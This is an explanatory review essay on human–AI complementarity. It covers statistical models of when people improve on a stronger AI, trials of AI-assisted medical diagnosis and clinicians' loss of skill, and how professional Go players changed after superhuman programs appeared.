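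The bleeding-risk figures also show why a stronger AI is harder to improve on. When the clinicians and the AI disagreed, the AI was right about 2.1 times as often. For their final decisions to be as accurate as the AI's, the clinicians had to be 2.1 times as likely to keep their own answer when they were right as when they were wrong. The actual ratio was about 1.3.

This requirement becomes much harder to meet as the AI's advantage grows. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task the person is right 80 percent of the time, the AI is right 99 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The person is right and the AI wrong in 0.8 percent of cases, while the AI is right and the person wrong in 19.8 percent. To meet the requirement, the person must be about 25 times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right.

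### Did participants get a chance to learn?

People might become more selective with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave participants no chance to do so. They reviewed all 74 studies in the meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten studies had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

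Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model, runs from −0.28 to 0.34 with feedback and from −0.37 to 0.00 without it. The researchers estimate an 84 percent probability that feedback is associated with higher synergy.

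The pattern was stronger when the AI explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made no significant difference overall, but Berger and colleagues separated the studies by feedback. When participants had both explanations and feedback, synergy was +0.30, though this estimate came from only 24 comparisons and its interval included zero. When they had explanations without feedback, synergy was −0.31, with an interval entirely below zero. Explanations may make both correct and incorrect answers more persuasive, and participants who never see the outcome cannot learn which explanations to distrust.

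All of this evidence is correlational. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others in otherwise identical conditions, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling separately for each other feature that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The direction of the association stayed the same each time, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

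If such experiments confirm the effect, it could come from two kinds of learning from feedback. People can learn that the AI is better than they are and that they should usually follow it, which brings the team up to the AI's level and synergy up to zero. They can also learn where the AI makes mistakes, which can take the team beyond the AI's level. In three studies with detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better AI over time if they had informative signals. This is clearer evidence of the first kind of learning than of the second.

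Feedback also depends on somebody knowing the right answer. The answer is easy enough to find for a weather forecast or a chess game. But when the AI is the best available judge of a question, people may wait years for an independent answer or never get one.

### How much a weaker partner can add

Even someone who uses the AI perfectly has less to add as it improves. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate the length of a bridge. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The person's error variance (the average squared error, so lower is better) stays at 1, while the AI's falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01.

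The best way to combine the two is a weighted average, with each estimate weighted in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. If the AI's variance is *v*, the person should get a weight of *v*/(1 + *v*), which is also the combined variance. With equal weights, the combined variance is (1 + *v*)/4.

| AI's variance | Best weight for the person | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
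| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.091 | 0.275 |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.0099 | 0.2525 |

When the two are equally good, adding the person halves the AI's variance. In the last row it cuts the variance by only 1 percent, from 0.01 to 0.0099. The person is as good as before, but the AI has hardly any error left to remove.

With equal weights, the team becomes worse than the AI alone once the AI's variance drops below one third. In the last row, equal weights make the team's variance 25 times the AI's, whereas ignoring the person entirely only forgoes a 1 percent reduction in variance. Including the person helps only if their weight is less than twice the ideal one. That leaves plenty of room for misjudgment in the first row, but in the last row any weight above about 2 percent does harm, and someone listening to advice is very unlikely to be able to tell a weight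 of 1 percent from one of 3 percent.

The person's small gain in this example comes from errors that partly cancel when two numbers are averaged. Some teams can't benefit from this, such as those that give each case to one member. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi studied teams whose loss is a weighted average of the members' losses. They proved that such a team cannot have synergy if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates this result. For such a team to have synergy, the person must be better than the AI on some kind of case, and there may be few of those when the AI is far ahead on average.

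### Shared mistakes

The bridge example also assumed independent errors, but people and AI often go wrong on the same cases, partly because the AI learned from what people wrote. This reduces what the person can add. The person's ideal weight falls to zero when the correlation between the errors equals the AI's typical error divided by the person's. If the AI's typical error is a tenth of the person's, as in the last row, a correlation of only 0.1 is enough. At higher correlations the ideal weight is negative, so moving the AI's estimate away from the person's could improve it.

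In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a limit of this kind for teams that combine two answers according to how confident each member is. They argue that no such rule can beat the better member when the correlation between the members' errors is above a certain threshold. They tested this on 4,000 human–AI pairs, mostly by using a formula to combine answers to an image-recognition task. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percent over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

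The general point is more reliable than the exact threshold. Guo and colleagues' simple formula for the threshold holds only when both members do little better than guessing, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the threshold rises or falls as the members become more accurate. They also exclude teams that reach a new answer by discussion, so their limit doesn't apply to two partners who work something out together.

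Combining people's answers with an AI's by calculation can succeed where giving people the AI's advice fails. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of doctors and AI systems together were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two made different errors. So a person's answer can contain useful information even if that person would have used the AI's advice badly.

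Another obstacle is that people often don't know how good the AI is at the task. A scientist can easily ask an AI to predict the results of a thousand experiments, but has to run the experiments to learn how accurate the predictions are. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a perfectly rational person in this position can be sure of gaining from the AI. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's, a cautious way of using it always exists that guarantees an improvement. If their errors tend to run in the same direction, the guarantee requires an AI that is better at the task or a person who is worse at it, in proportion to the correlation between their errors. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move from complementing people towards replacing them.

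They then measured the correlation for OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, using two collections of human forecasts. It was 0.22 for the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for questions about future events. The unusually high second figure may partly reflect a problem common to both sets of forecasts on those questions, since each has an average squared error of around 0.5, while always answering "50 percent" would give 0.25.

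Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions, such as asking it to take a contrarian view. In 12 attempts, the correlation between the AI's errors and people's became negative once, for the social science experiments. In that case, the best combination of human and AI forecasts had about 6 percent less error than the human forecasts alone, corrected for systematic bias. They conclude that developers would have to train AI to supply what people miss, because instructing it to do so isn't reliable.

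### A model of when people stop helping

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) combines the AI's ability, what it has in common with the person, and the person's misuse of it in one model. The model starts with the value of information, which is how much a piece of information would reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly. The value of the AI's information to a person therefore depends on how much it would add to what the person already knows.

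That can be more than the AI's information is worth by itself. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy patients, independently. If only one of them is consulted and raises an alarm, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5 percent. If both raise an alarm, it is 83 percent. Two alarms could therefore justify treatment when one might not. By contrast, an AI that summarizes an X-ray an expert has already read may add almost nothing, however accurate it is.

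The person's actual gain is the value of what the AI adds minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty exceeds that value, the AI's advice leaves the person worse off.

To see when this happens, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of equally informative clues about some unknown number. The person and the AI each have some of the clues, and a more capable AI has more of them. Information overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI has 150 clues and the person has 60 of those, the overlap is 40 percent. As long as the AI improves by drawing more clues at random from the same sources, the person already has about the same share of the new clues, so the overlap stays about the same. The researchers therefore treat overlap as a property of the field.

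The person in this model shows correlation neglect, which means they treat the AI's answer as entirely new evidence and so count any clue they share with the AI twice. If a doctor and an AI both suspect a disease because of the same test result, the AI's agreement will make the doctor more certain than is justified. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists treated AI predictions this way.

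Write *h* for the precision of the person's information (1 divided by its error variance), *a* for the precision of the AI's, *p* for the precision of what both know before they see any clues, and λ for the overlap. The expected squared errors are:

- Person alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)
- Team: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

The second term in the team's error comes from the overlap. Without overlap, this term disappears, and correlation neglect does no harm because the AI's evidence really is new.

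Comparing these errors gives two thresholds for the AI's capability. Above the augmentation threshold, (2λ − 1)(*p* + *h*), the team beats the person alone. This threshold matters only when the overlap exceeds one half. Below one half, even a weak AI helps. Above the automation threshold, the AI alone beats the team. Amin and colleagues give a longer formula for this threshold, but exceeding it is equivalent to 2λ*a* exceeding *h*(1 + *h*/(*p* + *a*)).

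The path to automation depends on the overlap. These figures set *p* and *h* to 1, so an AI with a capability of 1 is as good as the person:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | never | AI capability below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | from 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

At low overlap, the team performs best from the start, until the AI alone overtakes it. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, so at first it would be better to withhold its advice. At high overlap (here, above 75 percent), the team is never best, and the task passes directly from the person to the AI.

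In all three cases, the AI working alone is the best arrangement by the time its capability is 1.55 times the person's. In fields like these, the cyborg period that Kulveit and Hadshar describe would end well before the AI was far ahead.

### Does automation have to win?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But their equations imply that this holds only if the AI has more than half of what the person knows. The quantity λ*a* measures the information that the person and the AI share, and for the AI alone to do best, twice that quantity must exceed *h*, which measures what the person knows, plus a small amount.

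The AI will pass this point if it can eventually obtain everything the person knows, but it never will if most of the person's knowledge stays out of its reach, however much it learns from other sources. In that case, the overlap can't stay fixed as the AI improves, because the AI runs out of new clues that the person also has. With no overlap at all, the team always beats the AI, even if the person never improves.

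When the AI is far more capable than the person, how much of the person's information it has can determine whether adding the person helps or hurts, but the effect is small either way. Suppose the AI's capability is 100, with *p* and *h* still 1. If the AI has 40 percent of the person's information, adding the person reduces its error by about 0.2 percent. If it has all of the person's information, adding the person increases its error by about 1 percent. Both effects are small because the person in the model knows exactly how accurate the AI is and gives its answer a weight of 98 percent. Their only mistake is counting shared clues twice.

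The people in the experiments did much worse than that. The clinicians who kept most of their wrong answers gave the AI far less weight than it deserved. The model leaves out the mistake that does more harm when the AI is far better, which is the one shown in the equal-weights column of the bridge example. Real teams could fall behind the AI sooner than the model implies, and by much more. But people who learned simply to follow the AI would match its performance without improving on it.

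In the model, automation never does better than keeping the person involved if the person uses the AI's information perfectly, because the extra information can only help and the person's time is free. An employer who has to pay for that time would be unlikely to do so for a 0.2 percent reduction in error, unless errors were extremely expensive. Better training in how to use AI could therefore keep the human contribution positive but too small to justify paying for it.

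The model also assumes that the person combines their own knowledge with the AI's, which people in these experiments did badly. The person could instead report what they know and let the AI or a formula set its weight. A system that could tell which clues it already had would not count them twice, and the person would still contribute whatever the AI could not find out for itself. Amin and colleagues give the example of certain physical observations made on the spot, though they note that new sensors could give the AI access to these too.

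## Medical diagnosis with systems that diagnose better than doctors

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Some programs now read certain scans better than most radiologists, but the tools that US regulators have approved typically assist a doctor, who makes the diagnosis and is responsible for it.

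### Radiologists with a better adviser

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether radiologists read chest X-rays better when they can see an AI's predictions (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026; results first circulated in 2023). They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them cases from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition.

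The researchers showed the radiologists X-rays either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

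The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing patients' clinical histories did reduce the average error in their probability estimates, by 4 percent.

The radiologists took the AI's advice into account and moved their estimates 18 percent closer to its predictions. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

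To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In terms of odds, the result is approximately:

new odds = (AI's evidence)^0.26 × (own odds)^0.88

"AI's evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction alone should multiply the odds of disease. If this evidence were independent of what the radiologist knew, both exponents should be 1. With an exponent of 0.26, a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only 1.8.

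Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts an assessment too little in the right direction still does better than one who doesn't adjust it. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray, an error called correlation neglect.

Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 40 percent probability of disease, while the AI estimates 30 percent. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the disease, because it is three times the usual rate. But the AI's estimate also takes the shadow into account, and if the AI normally gives a higher figure when such a shadow is disease, the radiologist has reason to lower the 40 percent estimate. With the weights above, the radiologist instead raises it to about 50 percent.

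The real radiologists did something similar. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their estimates on average, when they should have lowered them. Someone who correctly combined the radiologist's judgment with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists, so a radiologist and the AI together could have been more accurate than the AI alone.

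### GPT-4 did better without the doctors

CheXpert could only assess X-rays, but a large language model can discuss a whole case. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US doctors to use either their normal reference sources or those sources plus OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

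Doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, which excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, about 16 points higher than doctors using it. This 16-point gap is less certain than the 2-point difference because it rests on only three runs of GPT-4 on the six cases.

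Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the questions put to GPT-4 may have mattered. They had refined their own instructions to it, while the doctors received no such help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists two other proposed explanations, that doctors stuck to their first impressions and that they dismissed correct suggestions. It points out that the trial tested none of the three.

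The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the doctors asked poor questions, they may never have seen GPT-4's best answer, and a hospital could build better instructions into its software. If they saw the right answer and rejected it, better instructions won't help much. The researchers saved the doctors' conversations with GPT-4, so someone could check how often each happened.

Other groups gained more from the same kind of help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to treat and follow up patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, against 32.4 percent for the rest. The students had more to gain than experienced doctors,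 and may also have been more willing to accept an answer they had not thought of. In one case, 85 percent of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did, so the students may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

### From written cases to patients

Clinicians had already chosen and summarized the facts in Goh's cases. In practice, much of diagnosis is deciding what to ask and examine, and an AI that does well on a prepared case may be worse at that.

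A study of emergency patients in Boston came closer to practice. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model real cases at three stages, from arrival in the emergency room to admission to the hospital. The model matched and often outperformed the doctors. The researchers did not tidy up the cases, but the model worked from health records, so hospital staff had already questioned and examined the patients. An early version of the study appeared in 2024 under a title that began *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

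Microsoft has tested whether an AI can choose its own questions. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with a short summary of a difficult case from a medical journal and must request every further fact or test. Another AI model holds the full file and reveals only what the system requests. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of the cases correctly, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. This is good evidence that the system can plan an investigation. But real patients may forget symptoms or be too embarrassed to mention them, and most don't have the sort of illness that gets into a medical journal.

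Doctors did better against AI when both had to hold a conversation. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared doctors with AI systems in 120 telehealth consultations, 30 for each of four groups. The doctors scored 84 percent for the quality of their lists of possible diagnoses and the better AI system scored 73 percent, though the confidence intervals overlap because there were so few consultations. The AI was furthest behind on empathy, checking what the patient had understood, and taking a thorough medical history.

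*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Before an urgent-care appointment, each patient described their complaint in a text chat with AMIE, which asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses. The patient's doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one on safety grounds.

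Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. AMIE had listed it in 90 percent of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75 percent. Graders who didn't know the source of each list found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors'. The doctors' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patients and see AMIE's work. But AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the diagnosis recorded in the chart, which would make AMIE look more accurate than it was. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, which Google has since replaced, so newer systems may be better at questioning patients.

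The largest of these trials to measure patient outcomes took place in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes during consultations. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

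Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and facilities, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as more appropriate. Because treatment failed for only about 2 percent of patients, even much better care would have been hard to detect in the outcomes.

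The reviewers also examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert, which flags something in the notes as wrong or harmful. They considered its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the reviewers judged their response unjustified in 716. So good advice often didn't change what the clinician did. The trial can't show whether the model would have done better alone, because no patients received care that way.

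### Three ways to divide the work

In one arrangement, the clinician decides with the AI's advice, as in the radiology experiment, Goh's trial and the Kenyan trial. This beats the AI alone only if the doctor can tell when the AI is wrong about a particular patient, which is difficult when the AI is usually right. The radiologists varied in this ability, and 48 percent of them improved with the AI's predictions. Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. Training might therefore help, although neither study tested it.

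Doctors use AI advice differently as they gain experience with it, but the change is not always easy to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is some reassurance, but many missed or falsely diagnosed clots would not affect such a broad measure.

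Alternatively, the AI could diagnose the cases it is confident about and refer the others to a doctor. The doctor then doesn't have to second-guess the AI, but must be able to diagnose the referred cases, which will tend to be the hard ones. Someone also has to check samples of the cases the AI diagnoses itself, because it won't refer a case when it is confident but wrong.

The radiology experiment offers some support for this arrangement. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists were with its help. When it was unsure, radiologists were better than the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to calculate who should read each X-ray for one condition, airspace opacity, counting a radiologist's time as $10 per case. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a missed diagnosis was extremely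 costly, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

The most accurate assignment of cases reduced errors and saved $4.90 per case in radiologists' time, compared with having radiologists read everything. But the researchers calculated this from experimental data and did not try the assignment on patients. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were receiving only the doubtful ones.

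A clinic can also divide the work by type of patient or stage of the consultation before the AI has assessed anyone. Doctors then have to do their share of the diagnosis without help and notice when a patient is in the wrong group. In the AMIE study, which partly followed this approach, patients with emergencies, known pregnancies or mental health complaints did not use the AI. For everyone else, the AI took a history and the doctor made the decisions. The study showed that a clinic could run such a system under close supervision, but it had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that patients did better.

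Assigning whole cases in advance would require knowing the types of patient that doctors still diagnose better than the AI does. The radiology results don't identify these types, because Agarwal and colleagues sorted the X-rays by the AI's predictions. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) also studies when to assign a case to the AI, a radiologist or both, but it uses readings from the same experiment, so it isn't independent evidence. Any division of cases also goes out of date as the AI improves, and the doctors' share will probably shrink.

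### Losing the skill to check

All three arrangements depend on doctors who can diagnose without AI, and using AI may make them worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can analyze the same video and mark suspicious spots, which helps doctors while it is switched on. Focus Taiwan's *AI helps colonoscopies detect more lesions in high-risk patients* (2026) reports a clinical trial in which doctors using AI found more adenomas in people at high risk of colorectal cancer.

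A 2025 study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of these patients afterwards, which is consistent with their having come to rely on the AI to direct their attention.

The study was observational, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, for example if doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Workloads or staffing may also have changed. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would help rule this out. Even if AI was the cause, the study can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just paying less attention when the AI was off. Doctors could probably correct a lapse of attention faster than they could regain a lost skill,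 but patients would be no safer in the meantime.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures don't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

Skill loss makes a doctor less useful as a check on the AI in two ways. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no diagnostic questions and gets 950 right, and a doctor answers them independently:

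| | Doctor is right 80% of the time | Doctor is right 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagrees when the AI is wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Disagrees when the AI is right | 190 | 285 |
| Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right | 17% | 11% |

The less skilled doctor catches fewer of the AI's mistakes and objects to many more of its correct answers. A hospital that investigated every disagreement would have to look into 320 instead of 230, and would find fewer errors. If it stopped investigating because the objections were so often wrong, it would lose the doctor's check on the AI.

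A doctor who has lost skill may simply agree with the AI more often. Doctors who have learned to use the AI well may also disagree with it less, so a hospital can't distinguish the two by counting disagreements. The hospital system with the lung-clot AI could do so by occasionally having its radiologists read scans without the AI and comparing their answers with a reliable diagnosis.

The arrangement affects how much practice doctors get. If the AI handles all the easy cases, new doctors may never see enough ordinary ones to recognize an unusual one. Reserving some cases for doctors to read unaided would preserve practice, but where the AI is clearly better, those patients would get less accurate diagnoses for the sake of future patients. A safer option is to have doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, though this takes as much of their time as working without AI.

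### What remains for doctors

Doctors still have information that the AI lacks. In the radiology experiment this was the clinical history, which hospitals found hard to share with developers because someone had to remove identifying details by hand. But AMIE now collects a history from patients itself. An AI has more trouble obtaining findings from a physical examination and what a doctor remembers from earlier visits. How long doctors keep this advantage depends partly on what hospitals choose to record and share.

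A diagnosis also doesn't determine the treatment. Two patients with the same slow-growing cancer may reasonably choose differently, because one wants every chance of a longer life and the other dreads the side effects. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) says that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options, which is consistent with the more practical plans that doctors made in the AMIE study. But AI can help with this work too, since GPT-4 improved doctors' answers about treatment in the trial with 92 doctors. The values that decide between treatments are the patient's, and the doctor's job is to find out what they are. A patient might one day prefer to discuss them with an AI.

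Consent requires patients to understand what they are agreeing to. In the telehealth study, checking the patient's understanding was among the AI's weakest points, but better training could change that. A patient may still want a person to explain a risky operation and take responsibility for recommending it, however well an AI could do so. That preference is a reason to keep the doctor even if the doctor doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

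Liability could also affect how doctors use an AI's advice. A doctor who might have to defend a missed diagnosis in court has a reason not to dismiss anything the AI flags. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether this explained their results. If it did, the radiologists should have revised their estimates only upward, but they also revised them downward when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. However, nobody could sue over these past cases, so fear of liability may have more influence in a hospital.

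Making doctors legally liable for an AI's mistakes does not make them able to find those mistakes. A radiologist who can no longer read scans well unaided can still sign the report and answer for it in court. The patient could then hold the radiologist responsible for a wrong diagnosis, but would have little extra protection against receiving one.

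## What people learn from game programs they cannot beat

Professional players of the board game Go have become better since programs overtook them, whereas doctors who rely on AI may lose some of their skill. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Each tries to enclose more of the board than the opponent, and captures stones by surrounding them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a free program of the same kind, Leela, came out in February 2017. Professionals can't consult a program during a tournament game, so any improvement in their moves there reflects their own skill.

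Jarrahi calls this lasting growth human augmentation. The team's gain over the person working alone is as misleading a measure of growth as it is of skill loss, because it can shrink when the person improves. The right comparison is again between the person's unaided scores before and after.

### Better moves, mostly early in the game

Minkyu Shin and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, using more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They measured decision quality by having a superhuman program estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, then comparing that with the chance after the program's own choice. They counted a move as novel if it did not appear in earlier games, and a game scored higher for novelty the sooner its first novel move came.

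Scientific American reports that the quality of Go players' decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Players also made novel moves more often. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were worse on average than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to drop traditional strategies and explore.

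*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes two related studies. In one, decision quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year of the free program's release, and leveled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved more. The other study compared professionals serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, with professionals who did. Only those with access improved significantly. This comparison is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although army service may have interfered with the soldiers' training in other ways.

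Access to a program may have helped players more than seeing its games did. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that players' decisions seemed to improve when they could see the AI's reasoning, such as the continuations it considered.

A player can raise their decision quality just by memorizing the openings the program rates highest, because the program also scores decision quality. Players did change their openings. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined standard corner sequences, defined as the first eight moves in a corner, in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular sequence of the AI era almost never appeared before 2017 but soon accounted for 18.7 percent of corners.

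It is harder to tell whether players' judgment has improved in the later stages of the game, where positions are too varied to memorize. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on the corner sequences and more on the later stages, so they might play those stages better simply because they have more time to think.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked at those later stages directly, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how far different parts of the board depend on each other. For a given position, they added a stone at random, many times, and used the program KataGo to see how this affected each group of stones and each contested area. They linked any two that tended to change together, more strongly if the two were close to each other. The overall measure, which they call tension,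 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. It is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once.

Professionals have played with more tension since 2016 than they did from 2000 to 2015, and their games are closer in tension to those of strong programs. General improvement doesn't explain the rise, because stronger amateurs play with less tension than weaker ones. But the rise began around 2008, when no program could beat a professional without a handicap, so superhuman AI can't explain all of it. Professionals still make more errors as fights accumulate in the late middle game, while the programs' error rates stay low. This suggests that players have become more willing to enter complicated positions, but not necessarily better at judging them.

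### Have players become more alike?

Players who learn from the same few programs have come to play more alike in the corners of the board. Choi and colleagues found that the four most popular corner sequences made up 8 to 13 percent of the total before 2017 and as much as 37 percent afterward. The effect was larger among the best players. By 2021, the ten most popular sequences accounted for 66.8 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth.

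Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied a much longer period, using 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, and found a smaller effect. He classified openings by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Variety in these two moves had reached its lowest point in 2012 and rose moderately when the programs appeared. The main families of openings are still those that people established in the 20th century, and programs trained without human games came to use similar ones.

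These results are compatible, since players can vary where they put their first stones and still follow the same eight moves once a corner fight starts. Convergence is also compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because everyone can copy a new sequence after it is first played, and familiar corner sequences can combine into a board that nobody has seen before.

In a survey of chess players in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 percent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made playing styles more alike, though the survey measured only their impressions and did not analyze their games.

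Even players who study the programs closely often choose different moves. Live in the Future, a website, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, studies with KataGo every morning and plays the move it rates highest 37.5 percent of the time. The average for professionals is 28.5 percent. Many of the other moves are probably almost as good, so these figures don't measure how often players make mistakes.

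Choi and colleagues think the best players changed most because the programs gave no explanations. A mathematician studying an AI's proof has an argument to follow, but a Go player had to work out why a move was good, which takes a lot of prior knowledge. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how go players disempower themselves to ai* argues that the programs are so strong that they are worse partners for reviewing a game than another person. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now explain their moves in English, which could help people learn faster if the explanation gives the real reason the move works.

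### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new ideas from a chess program and teach them to some of the world's best players. AlphaZero was a good choice because it had learned none of its strategy from people. It started with only the rules and mastered chess in a matter of hours (Google DeepMind, 2026).

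When AlphaZero assesses a position, each layer of its neural network turns the board into a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues studied two layers, each with 16,384 numbers. They assumed that an idea, which they call a concept, corresponds to a direction, meaning a set of weights with one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

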